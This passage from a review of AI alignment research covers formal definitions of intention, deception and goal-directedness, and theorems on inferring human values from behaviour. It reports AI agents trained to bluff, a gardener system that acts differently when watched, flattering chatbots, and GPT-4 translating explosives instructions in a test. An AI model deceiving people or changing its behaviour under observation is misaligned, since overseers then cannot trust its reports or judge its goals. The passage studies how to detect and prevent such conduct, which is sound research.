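Ward and colleagues fix this by attaching intentions to settings. They hold the outcome fixed only in some settings and look for the smallest group of settings that makes an alternative act at least as good. The raid is now worth 100 on average, and staying at home would be worth 110 if the raid's deaths were certain on ordinary nights. Earthquake nights drop out of the comparison because the deaths happen then whatever he does. Ward and colleagues prove that, in general, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

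Their rule, oddly, can treat an unlikely outcome as unintended even when the agent wanted it, although they want unlikely outcomes to count. Suppose there are no earthquakes, and the terror bomber's bombs hit the crowded centre 95 times in 100 and otherwise drift onto a suburb, killing people either way. If the deaths were certain whatever he did, but only on the nights when the bombs would hit the centre, staying at home would be worth 95, more than the raid's 90. Those nights are the smallest group that makes staying at home better, so the rule counts the deaths in the suburb as unintended, even though he wanted them just as much.

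The choice of variables matters more. Many real terror bombers wanted to kill civilians to frighten a government into surrender. If the model has one variable for deaths and makes surrender depend on it, the bomber intends the deaths under both definitions. But if the modeller adds a variable for bombs hitting houses, and makes both deaths and surrender depend on that, the bomber intends to hit the houses but not to kill anyone in them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using a single variable for hitting and killing the man when the agent cannot imagine hitting him without killing him. This advice is sensible for a person but hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows what a language model can imagine.

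Both definitions also leave out what lawyers call indirect intent. Hal Ashton's list of requirements for definitions of algorithmic intent includes the case of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. Ashton counts the passengers' deaths as murder, even though the bomber gains nothing from them. Under both definitions the deaths are unintended, like those of the civilians in the strategic bomber's raid. An AI proven never to intend harm in this sense could still cause any amount of harm that it foresaw but did not need.

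### What GPT-4 intended

Applying either definition requires knowing the agent's variables, its beliefs about how they affect each other, its utility function and the alternatives it could have chosen. One can ask a pilot about these, but a language model contains no explicit utility function or causal graph, and its answers to questions about them may be wrong.

Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version. A tester makes an outcome certain, lets the system know, and checks whether it changes its policy. If it does, it intended that outcome, subject to the same conditions about smallest groups. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with their main definition when the system responds optimally to every intervention and leaves its fallback policy only for a strict gain. They think GPT-4 comes close enough to this, since it adapts to changes in its prompt.

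The first application was to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to get a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, the reason it ran there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

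Ward and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether someone who seemed to be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added to the prompt that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another case, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user said "banana", and kept hinting if the user said "apple".

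The test gave an ambiguous result in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have known all along and weighed helpfulness against harm differently after the new sentence, in which case perhaps it did intend to. The test cannot separate these readings, because adding a sentence to a prompt can change the model's understanding of the situation as well as which outcomes are certain. The cases are also single exchanges chosen as demonstrations,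 and there are unlimited ways to word an intervention.

### Deception

A standard philosophical definition is that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. In 2023 Ward and three co-authors turned this into a definition for causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give it in a short form. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

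1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Leaving "believes" undefined would make the definition vague again, so the term is replaced with a test of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

Their example is a war game in which an army is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only its general knows which. He can defend or retreat. The enemy sees his choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the army is weak. The general gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits his army, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Suppose he always defends and the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. When the army is weak, he gets 2 by bluffing and would get 1 by retreating. The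 enemy does well too, because a defending army is strong 90 percent of the time. These policies form a Nash equilibrium.

When the army is weak, the general meets all three conditions for deceiving the enemy. He intends the enemy's decision not to attack, because if that decision were certain he would rather retreat and get 3. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. By the behavioural test, the general does not believe that the army is strong, because he defends whether it is strong or weak.

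The definition correctly excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun, people leave their umbrellas at home, and it rains. She would have predicted rain if she had seen signs of it, so she believed her forecast, and condition 3 fails. But a forecaster who predicts sun every day without looking at the data, because she wants people to visit the beach she owns, would have predicted sun whatever the weather. By this test she does not believe her forecast, so the definition counts it as deception on rainy days. Many people would agree, though some would call her reckless instead.

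True but misleading statements also count as deception under this definition. For example, a client asks a broker whether a fund is safe. She wants the sale, so she answers truthfully that the fund has never lost money, though she knows it opened last month. He buys it, falsely believing that it is safe, and she does not share that belief. The definition does not depend on the meaning of what S says, so it does not matter that her answer is true.

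Silence counts as deception if the game includes it as a choice. For example, a man sells a car with bad brakes and doesn't mention them. The buyer would not have bought it if he had known, and if the sale had been certain, the seller would have been as willing to speak up as to stay silent. This meets all three conditions for deception. Whether it is deception in the ordinary sense depends on whether the seller owed the buyer an explanation, and the game has no variable for that.

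The short form also counts some cases that hardly anyone would call deception, since it does not require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a shopper has heard a false rumour that a shop is closing tomorrow. The owner, who has not heard it, offers an honest discount, and the shopper buys today because of both. This counts as deception because the owner intentionally caused the purchase, the shopper has a false belief that affects it, and the owner does not believe the shop is closing. The short form also misses some lies, because its test for belief does not count a false belief that the listener never acts on.

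The hardest case is a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One could test whether the model believes this by putting the opposite finding in its prompt. If its answer changes, it believed the falsehood and was not deceiving anyone. If it repeats the falsehood anyway, the test implies that it does not believe it, and whether it is deceiving depends on condition 1. A model that only continues text in a likely way would give the same answer whatever the user went on to do, so it intends nothing about the user's decision and does not deceive. But another model might give the same answer, word for word, because users like to hear it, and would stop if their approval were guaranteed. That model could meet all three conditions if approving counts as the user's decision.

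Applying the definition to a language model requires a game graph, a proposition, the listener's policy, and a way to make the model "observe" something. A sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for an observation, because the model may not treat it as true.

All of this is available in small games. Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent to play the general against an enemy with a fixed policy, and it learned to bluff. They then tried two remedies. One trains the agent in an altered game where its decision has no effect on the enemy's. The other, called shielding, checks each better policy that training finds and rejects it if it deceives in any setting. Both produced the best honest policy. In a second game, the agent could earn something only by telling another player which of three numbers to bet on, and one time in ten it could earn more by naming the wrong one. Removing the agent's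 influence on the other player left it with nothing to learn, while shielding again found the best honest policy. The shield never misses deception, as defined, because it checks every setting, but the second game has only six. Sahbane and colleagues expect such checks to become intractable in realistic problems. The shield also needs a safe policy to start from.

### Deception and confusion

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) defines deception without referring to beliefs or causal graphs. In one example, two AI systems each look after a garden for an owner who wants native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha has come to think that beauty means symmetry, and openly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers plain grass, which is less work. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and replaces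 them with grass afterwards.

Let H be the goal that the owner intends, A the system's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O whether anyone is observing. Young measures how much one of these reveals about another by their mutual information, written I. Confusion, which Young also calls goal drift, means that I(H; A) is low: the system's goal has little to do with the owner's. Deception means that

I(A; B | O = 1) is much smaller than I(A; B | O = 0),

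so that behaviour reveals much less about the system's goal when somebody is watching.

Suppose training is equally likely to produce a gardener that wants flowers and one that wants grass. If the ones that want grass plant flowers during visits and grass at other times, a gardener's behaviour during visits gives no information about its goal, and its behaviour at other times gives one bit. If every gardener always plants what it wants, both figures are one bit. But if there is only one gardener and its goal is fixed, both figures are zero however it behaves, because there was no uncertainty about its goal. The formula therefore describes a population of systems, while a company usually wants to know about the particular system it is about to release.

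The formula also does not require anyone to hold a false belief. A gardener could tell its owner at the start that it will follow her instructions when she is present and its own judgement when she is away. If it then does so, it satisfies the inequality without misleading anyone.

Young stresses that an evaluator sees only a model's behaviour, which may be the same under two different goals. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake may have acquired the goal of pleasing people, or it may aim at accuracy and flatter only when it thinks someone is scoring it. To tell which, researchers would have to vary whether the chatbot thinks it is being watched, or examine its internal workings.

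Detectors of deception are difficult to test because researchers need examples they know are deceptive, and labelling those examples requires knowing what the model believed and intended. Ward and colleagues mention a 2023 lie detector for language models whose designers left intention out of their definition of lying, because nobody had clearly defined intention for such models. Researchers can be fairly sure of the label when they tell a model to lie, but a detector that works on those lies may not work on lies the model tells for its own reasons. Ward and colleagues could not determine what GPT-4 intended when it translated the instructions for C-4, even though they had the whole exchange.

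### The goals of mice and thermostats

The behavioural test for intention assumes that the system being tested is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slipped three times in four, a mouse that had learned this would go left and still get the cheese 70 percent of the time. The mouse counts as an agent because it adapts in this way. The same kind of experiment separates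 ends from means. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means.

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that takes the results of such experiments and returns a graph showing which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which agent they belong to. They prove that the graph is correct under five assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent responds optimally to every change, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. A programmer can control variables this way in a simulation, but nobody can do so in the world where a chatbot's users live.

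A wrong graph can lead designers to miss an incentive. In an earlier design, a recommender system aimed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and its designers concluded from their graph that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly build user models from past clicks. If they do so here, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and through it the system's policy. The system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which the original graph did not show.

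A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone changed the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning systems, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer learns. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but it can respond to a change described in its prompt. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on whether responding in this way is enough to meet the definition.

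MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score in place of a yes or no. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Give it a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To predict its behaviour, use a family of models of a mouse that wants cheese, with more or less skill:

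P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

With β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes towards the cheese. The model predicts the mouse best at β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where the probability of going towards the cheese is exactly 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to what the mouse does, minus the same average for a coin toss, which gives −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues call this "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because each model in the family is as random as it can be at its level of skill.

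Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm each hour, and a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The utility is 1 for a comfortable hour and −1 for an uncomfortable one. The thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores 0.69 an hour, the maximum. Scores add up over decisions, so it scores 16.6 in a day, far more than the best mouse, which makes only one choice. If someone swaps the wires so that the signal for "on" turns the heater off, the thermostat makes the room uncomfortable every hour but still scores 0.69 an hour, because a policy that always does the worst thing is as predictable as one that always does the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

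A thermostat is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The score measures how strongly a system's behaviour, in the situations it actually met, supports its having a goal over acting by pure chance. Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns what would happen in other situations. People who worry about AI systems resisting correction are concerned with those other situations, since a thermostat gets the maximum score but does not find a way around someone who unplugs it.

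MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent tries to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent move at random more often. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal also fell, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed higher when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if only those squares were its goal.

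Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment and choosing the variables that the goal might concern. If those variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, because there is always a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it took. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the chosen variables leave out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

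Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse's score for wanting cheese is 0 whatever it does, so a mouse that is searching hard scores the same as one that doesn't care. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the score gives no way to choose. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the goal, so the highest score may be for a means rather than the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on the modeller's choices, but a measure can still be useful if whoever reports the score also states the choice of variables.

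### Trying and being able

A further difficulty is that failure can come from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result).

In one set of tasks, a model stacks blocks that are between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure them as often as it likes, with some error each time. In one example, it has to build the highest tower it can from two of three blocks. Two blocks picked at random average 15 cm in total. If the model measures well enough to reach 16.2 cm but its towers average 15.6, it scores 0.5, because it achieves half the improvement over random choice that it could have. A thermostat scores 1 because it always does everything it is able to do.

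To estimate the best result, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, for instance by asking for the height of a single block, and then simulated a model that used all of its abilities in the full task. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most scored below 1, especially on tasks that required gathering information, because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still current. The method needs no causal graph, but it works only where the researcher sets the goal and can split the task into parts. It measures how hard a model tries at an assigned task,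 and cannot reveal unknown goals.

Finding such goals may require examining a model's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with 10 grids for each combination of size and wall density and 10 attempts at each grid. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the door was removed but the key remained, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

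An observer could conclude from this that the model has a weak goal of collecting keys, or that it wrongly expected to need the key. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that look like a failure to pursue the goal may therefore be reasonable given a faulty map. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* had already suggested defining dangerous systems as those that explicitly represent their goals internally, while warning that this might not cover every dangerous system. The probes are only partial evidence of such a representation, since they found where the model places a goal square that its instructions had named. Arghal and colleagues also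 cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that behaviour can reveal an agent's goals only up to a limit, which depends on how far the agent's picture of the world differs from the world itself.

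## Theorems on learning human values from behaviour

Brown and colleagues' definition of an aligned policy assumes a person with a reward function R. Few people could write down their reward function, so an AI would have to infer it from what they do or say, a task researchers call value learning. The best-studied form is inverse reinforcement learning. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward, inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do.

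*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question of whether an objective can be inferred from behaviour to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimally controlled system could work out the cost function being minimized. In the 1970s, economists asked the same question about people's choices.

An AI that only copies what people do fails when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A car that repeats a good driver's movements will soon hit something because the traffic is different each time, but the driver's preferences about speed and distance still apply. Abbeel and Ng assumed that these preferences were a weighted sum of known features of the road. They guaranteed that the AI would drive about as well as the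 driver by the driver's own standard, but not that it would recover the true weights.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) notes that a constant reward function, such as one that is zero everywhere, makes any behaviour optimal. To avoid such solutions, the paper suggests picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and a person always chooses cake over salad, this rule gives cake a reward of 1 and salad a reward of −1. But her choices fit rewards of 0.2 for cake and 0.1 for salad equally well, so the rule is a convention for choosing among reward functions that explain her behaviour.

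### Cake or salad

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally, but people procrastinate, misjudge odds and break their diets. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour without knowing in advance what she wants or how well she pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and her planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases, and her behaviour is the policy p(R). An observer looks for a pair (p, R) that produces this policy. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that it knows the policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

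Suppose a woman always picks cake when a café offers cake or salad. At least three pairs produce this policy:

- She is rational and fond of cake. Cake is worth 1 to her and salad 0, and her planner picks whatever is worth most.
- She is indifferent and acts by a fixed rule. Both dishes are worth 0, and her planner returns "cake" whatever reward function it is given.
- She is perversely irrational and averse to cake. Cake is worth −1 and salad 0, and her planner picks whatever is worth least.

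Watching her for another ten years, at lunch or elsewhere, would not distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. In the rational account, for instance, the reward is 1 for whatever she would do in a given situation and 0 for everything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there exists a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy proves this. So the woman's behaviour is compatible with her loving salad, or with any other reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive an ought from an is without some further premise.

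Now suppose that an AI has to order her lunch. If it orders cake and she values cake at −1 and salad at 1, she loses 2 compared with the best order, which is the largest loss possible. Ordering salad risks the same loss in the opposite case. If the AI tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1 in both cases. Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017 that the AI cannot guarantee a smaller expected loss, since for any policy it follows without knowing the reward, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

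A similar ambiguity causes scientists no trouble. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever favour one over the other, but in practice nobody needs to choose, since engineers get the same numbers from both. The three accounts of the woman in the café also make the same predictions, yet an AI trying to please her has to choose between them. If it accepts the first, it will bring her cake, and if it accepts the third, it will keep cake away from her.

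### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The third account looks contorted, and scientists usually prefer simpler hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

The shortest program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more line, which applies the planner to the reward function, to output the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three accounts above, for instance by pairing a planner that always returns that policy with a reward of zero. So each of the three accounts has a program at most a few lines longer than that shortest program.

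Both parts of the true pair can also be reversed. The new reward function is the negative of the old one, and the new planner treats every reward function as if it were its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is at most slightly longer. Reversing the parts again gives back the original, so the argument gives no reason to think that the true pair is the shorter of the two. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

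Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity favours the wrong accounts, because any account that people would find reasonable is much longer than the three above. Their main argument is that a reasonable account has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account has to state how much of each price was bias and how much was taste. People's judgements about this vary with their culture and even with the order in which they are asked questions, so the account has to include information that the behaviour does not supply. Statisticians usually halve an account's probability for each extra binary digit in its program. If the reasonable account needs 50 more digits than the indifferent one, it starts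 out about a quadrillion times less likely, and no evidence can close the gap because both fit the evidence perfectly.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the reasonable account. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. Their result rests partly on judgement because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But designing a language to make the right account short would require already knowing that account.

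Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent account among the simplest. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the same account, since its reward is always zero. Requiring only the planner to be simple favours the account in which the woman is perfectly rational and wants to do everything she does, including what she later regrets.

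### What different kinds of data reveal

If the observer does know how the person plans, much less remains uncertain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would narrow it down without settling it. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations, and they treat the purpose of the exercise, such as finding the best policy, as another function g. The remaining uncertainty does no harm if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

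f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In words, any two reward functions that the data cannot tell apart must give the same answer to the question that somebody wants answered.

Suppose the observer knows that the woman always makes the best choice. Her lunches then show that she prefers cake to salad, but not by how much. Cake might be worth 1 and salad 0, or cake 0.51 and salad 0.5. The difference doesn't matter if the AI only has to order for her at the same café, but it does if the AI has to decide whether to drive for an hour to find her a slice.

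Her mistakes would reveal more. A common assumption is that people choose as the mouse does in MacDermott and colleagues' model, taking better options more often. If d is the difference in reward between cake and salad, she picks cake with probability

e^d / (1 + e^d).

If she picks cake 80 percent of the time, the difference between the two rewards, d, is ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer now knows how much more she likes cake, but not whether the two rewards are 1.39 and 0 or 11.39 and 10.

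The same effect appears when people compare pieces of behaviour, as with the clips of the simulated backflips. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's errors follow this kind of formula, unlimited comparisons determine the whole reward function except the rewards for events that cannot happen. Comparisons without errors reveal less. Suppose the woman always ranks cake above soup and soup above salad. If cake is worth 1 to her and salad 0, soup is worth something in between. One café always has soup, and another has cake half the time and only salad otherwise. The second café is worth 0.5 to her, and the AI cannot tell whether soup is worth more or less than that. If she sometimes ranked soup above cake but hardly ever ranked salad above soup, the AI could infer that soup is worth nearly as much as cake and send her to the first café.

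Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring values from behaviour depends heavily on the exact formula assumed for people's errors. Real people make mistakes for reasons that no such formula captures, and an AI that relies on the formula will treat those mistakes as evidence of what they want.

Uncertainty about a person's reward can be harmless until circumstances change. Suppose the café also offers a "chef's choice", which is cake or salad with equal chances, and the AI learns that this option is worth 0.5 to the woman on average. Getting cake this way might be worth 1 and salad 0, or the reverse. The difference doesn't matter until a new chef starts serving cake nine times in ten, which makes the option worth either 0.9 or 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that many kinds of data leave the reward completely undetermined wherever the chances of different outcomes have changed since the AI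 learned the reward. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action as well as with the action itself.

### Supplying what behaviour leaves out

One reply is to watch people in several environments. Suppose that every afternoon the woman either stays at home, which is worth 0, or walks to a café and eats cake. A reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, and she chooses by the same formula as before. She goes on 86 percent of afternoons, so going is worth 1.8 to her. The cake may be worth 2 and the walk nothing, since 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, or the walk may be worth 1.8 and the cake nothing. Cao and colleagues prove that when people choose this way, their behaviour in a single environment is consistent with any value for how much they expect to gain from each situation onward.

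Now suppose that the café closes without notice on half of days. If she goes for the sake of the cake, the outing is worth only 0.9 and she will go on 71 percent of afternoons. If she goes for the sake of the walk, she will still go on 86 percent. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments that differ enough in ways like this determines the reward function up to an added constant, which would not change any choice. Watching two people with the same rewards but different degrees of patience can also determine the reward function to this extent.

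Their theorem assumes that the woman chooses by the formula in both environments. Without that assumption, she may follow a fixed rule of going out on 86 percent of ordinary days and 71 percent of uncertain ones, in which case her reward function can be anything. So observing her in more environments can remove the ambiguity that Ng and Russell noticed, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

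An observer may even learn more about a person's values if the person is irrational, provided the observer knows in what way. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who stands near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

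Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an AI could learn people's biases from data. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that wrongly believes she overvalues immediate pleasures could conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. To avoid building in such a mistake, they trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then used it to infer the person's rewards.

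"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a person's values from behaviour alone. This assumption is not enough, because an observer could still conclude that someone who does well at every task has the opposite goals and is failing at them as badly as possible. The paper therefore tries two further assumptions separately: that the AI knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks, and that the person is close to optimal.

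They tested the method on simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some were overconfident or underconfident, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning gained. That second finding reflects the networks of 2019 and may not hold for current ones, but an added assumption is needed whatever the network.

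Since 2019, language models have become an obvious place to look for these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's wants and lapses, and that their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". Language models train on text full of judgements that rely on these assumptions, such as novels and advice columns that distinguish between what somebody wanted and what he did. A current model that reads about a man who orders cake an hour after swearing off sugar is likely to reply that he gave in to temptation, and very unlikely to reply that he hates cake and always picks what he likes least.

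The theorem still holds in this case, because writing is behaviour too. A person's complete policy includes everything she would ever write, and a planner that ignores its reward function can produce all of it. But the theorem doesn't limit prediction, and a model can learn from text how people would interpret the man with the cake. The normative assumption is that this interpretation correctly describes what he wants. In ordinary cases it is a mild assumption that most people would accept, and it makes the model a black-box judge of what people want. It becomes a problem when people's interpretations conflict. The text includes the cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, so something in the model's training has to determine which interpretation it gives.

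Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that, in the papers they reviewed, researchers increasingly replace human raters with language models or simulated people, a trend they call "alignment without humans". They worry that this will close off other ways for people to contest the values in these systems. They also quote a 2025 finding by Mazeika and others that language models' choices fit a utility function more closely as the models become more capable. They doubt that this should surprise anyone, given that developers train the models with methods that already assume utility theory. The finding also concerns the models' own preferences, and a model could have very consistent preferences while misjudging what people prefer.

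Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the process that leads to a choice as a different source of evidence. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want Bob, think from his manner that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. If Alice were a program, an engineer could read which calculation it performed, which can't be determined from her policy alone. But the engineer would have to be confident that the variables mean what their names suggest, and variables in a human brain have no names.

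### One reward function per person

All of these results assume that a person has a single, unchanging reward function. This is trivially true if the function only has to fit her behaviour, because a function that rewards exactly what she does always fits. The assumption is substantive only if the function is also meant to represent what she values, so that an AI would serve her well by maximizing it. Critics reject this stronger claim.

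In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the usual view "preferentist". On this view, preferences adequately represent human values, rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and matching an AI to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. They want alignment to use richer models that include how people with limited time and attention evaluate their options and weigh unlike values against each other. They also want systems that can reason about whether a preference is a good one. For example, a man who has sworn off sugar prefers cake when he sees it but wishes he didn't. Someone who fits a reward function to his lunches has to treat one of these preferences as his value and the other as noise, though he might say he is still making up his mind.

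Researchers also dispute whether a reward function can express everything that people prefer. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite a 2021 argument by Silver and others that it can, and two papers from 2023 that challenge this under particular formalizations. For example, a parent with one slice of cake and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the slice to either child outright. If the reward depends only on who gets the cake, the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between the rewards for the two outcomes. It cannot be higher than both, so no such reward fits the parent's preference. A reward function can fit it if the description of the outcome includes how the parent chose. Such repairs are always possible, but each one adds to the list of things a reward might depend on, which leaves more to infer from the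 data.

Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common the assumption is by reading 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent relied on maximizing utility in some form. Only 9 percent specified whose values the AI should follow rather than treating values as universal. These figures describe one part of the field, because the sample grew out of four well-known papers, mostly on training AI systems with human feedback. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing a reward is built into that method. They also report that 53 percent of the papers treated values as unchanging, but the people classifying the papers agreed on that question only about half the time.

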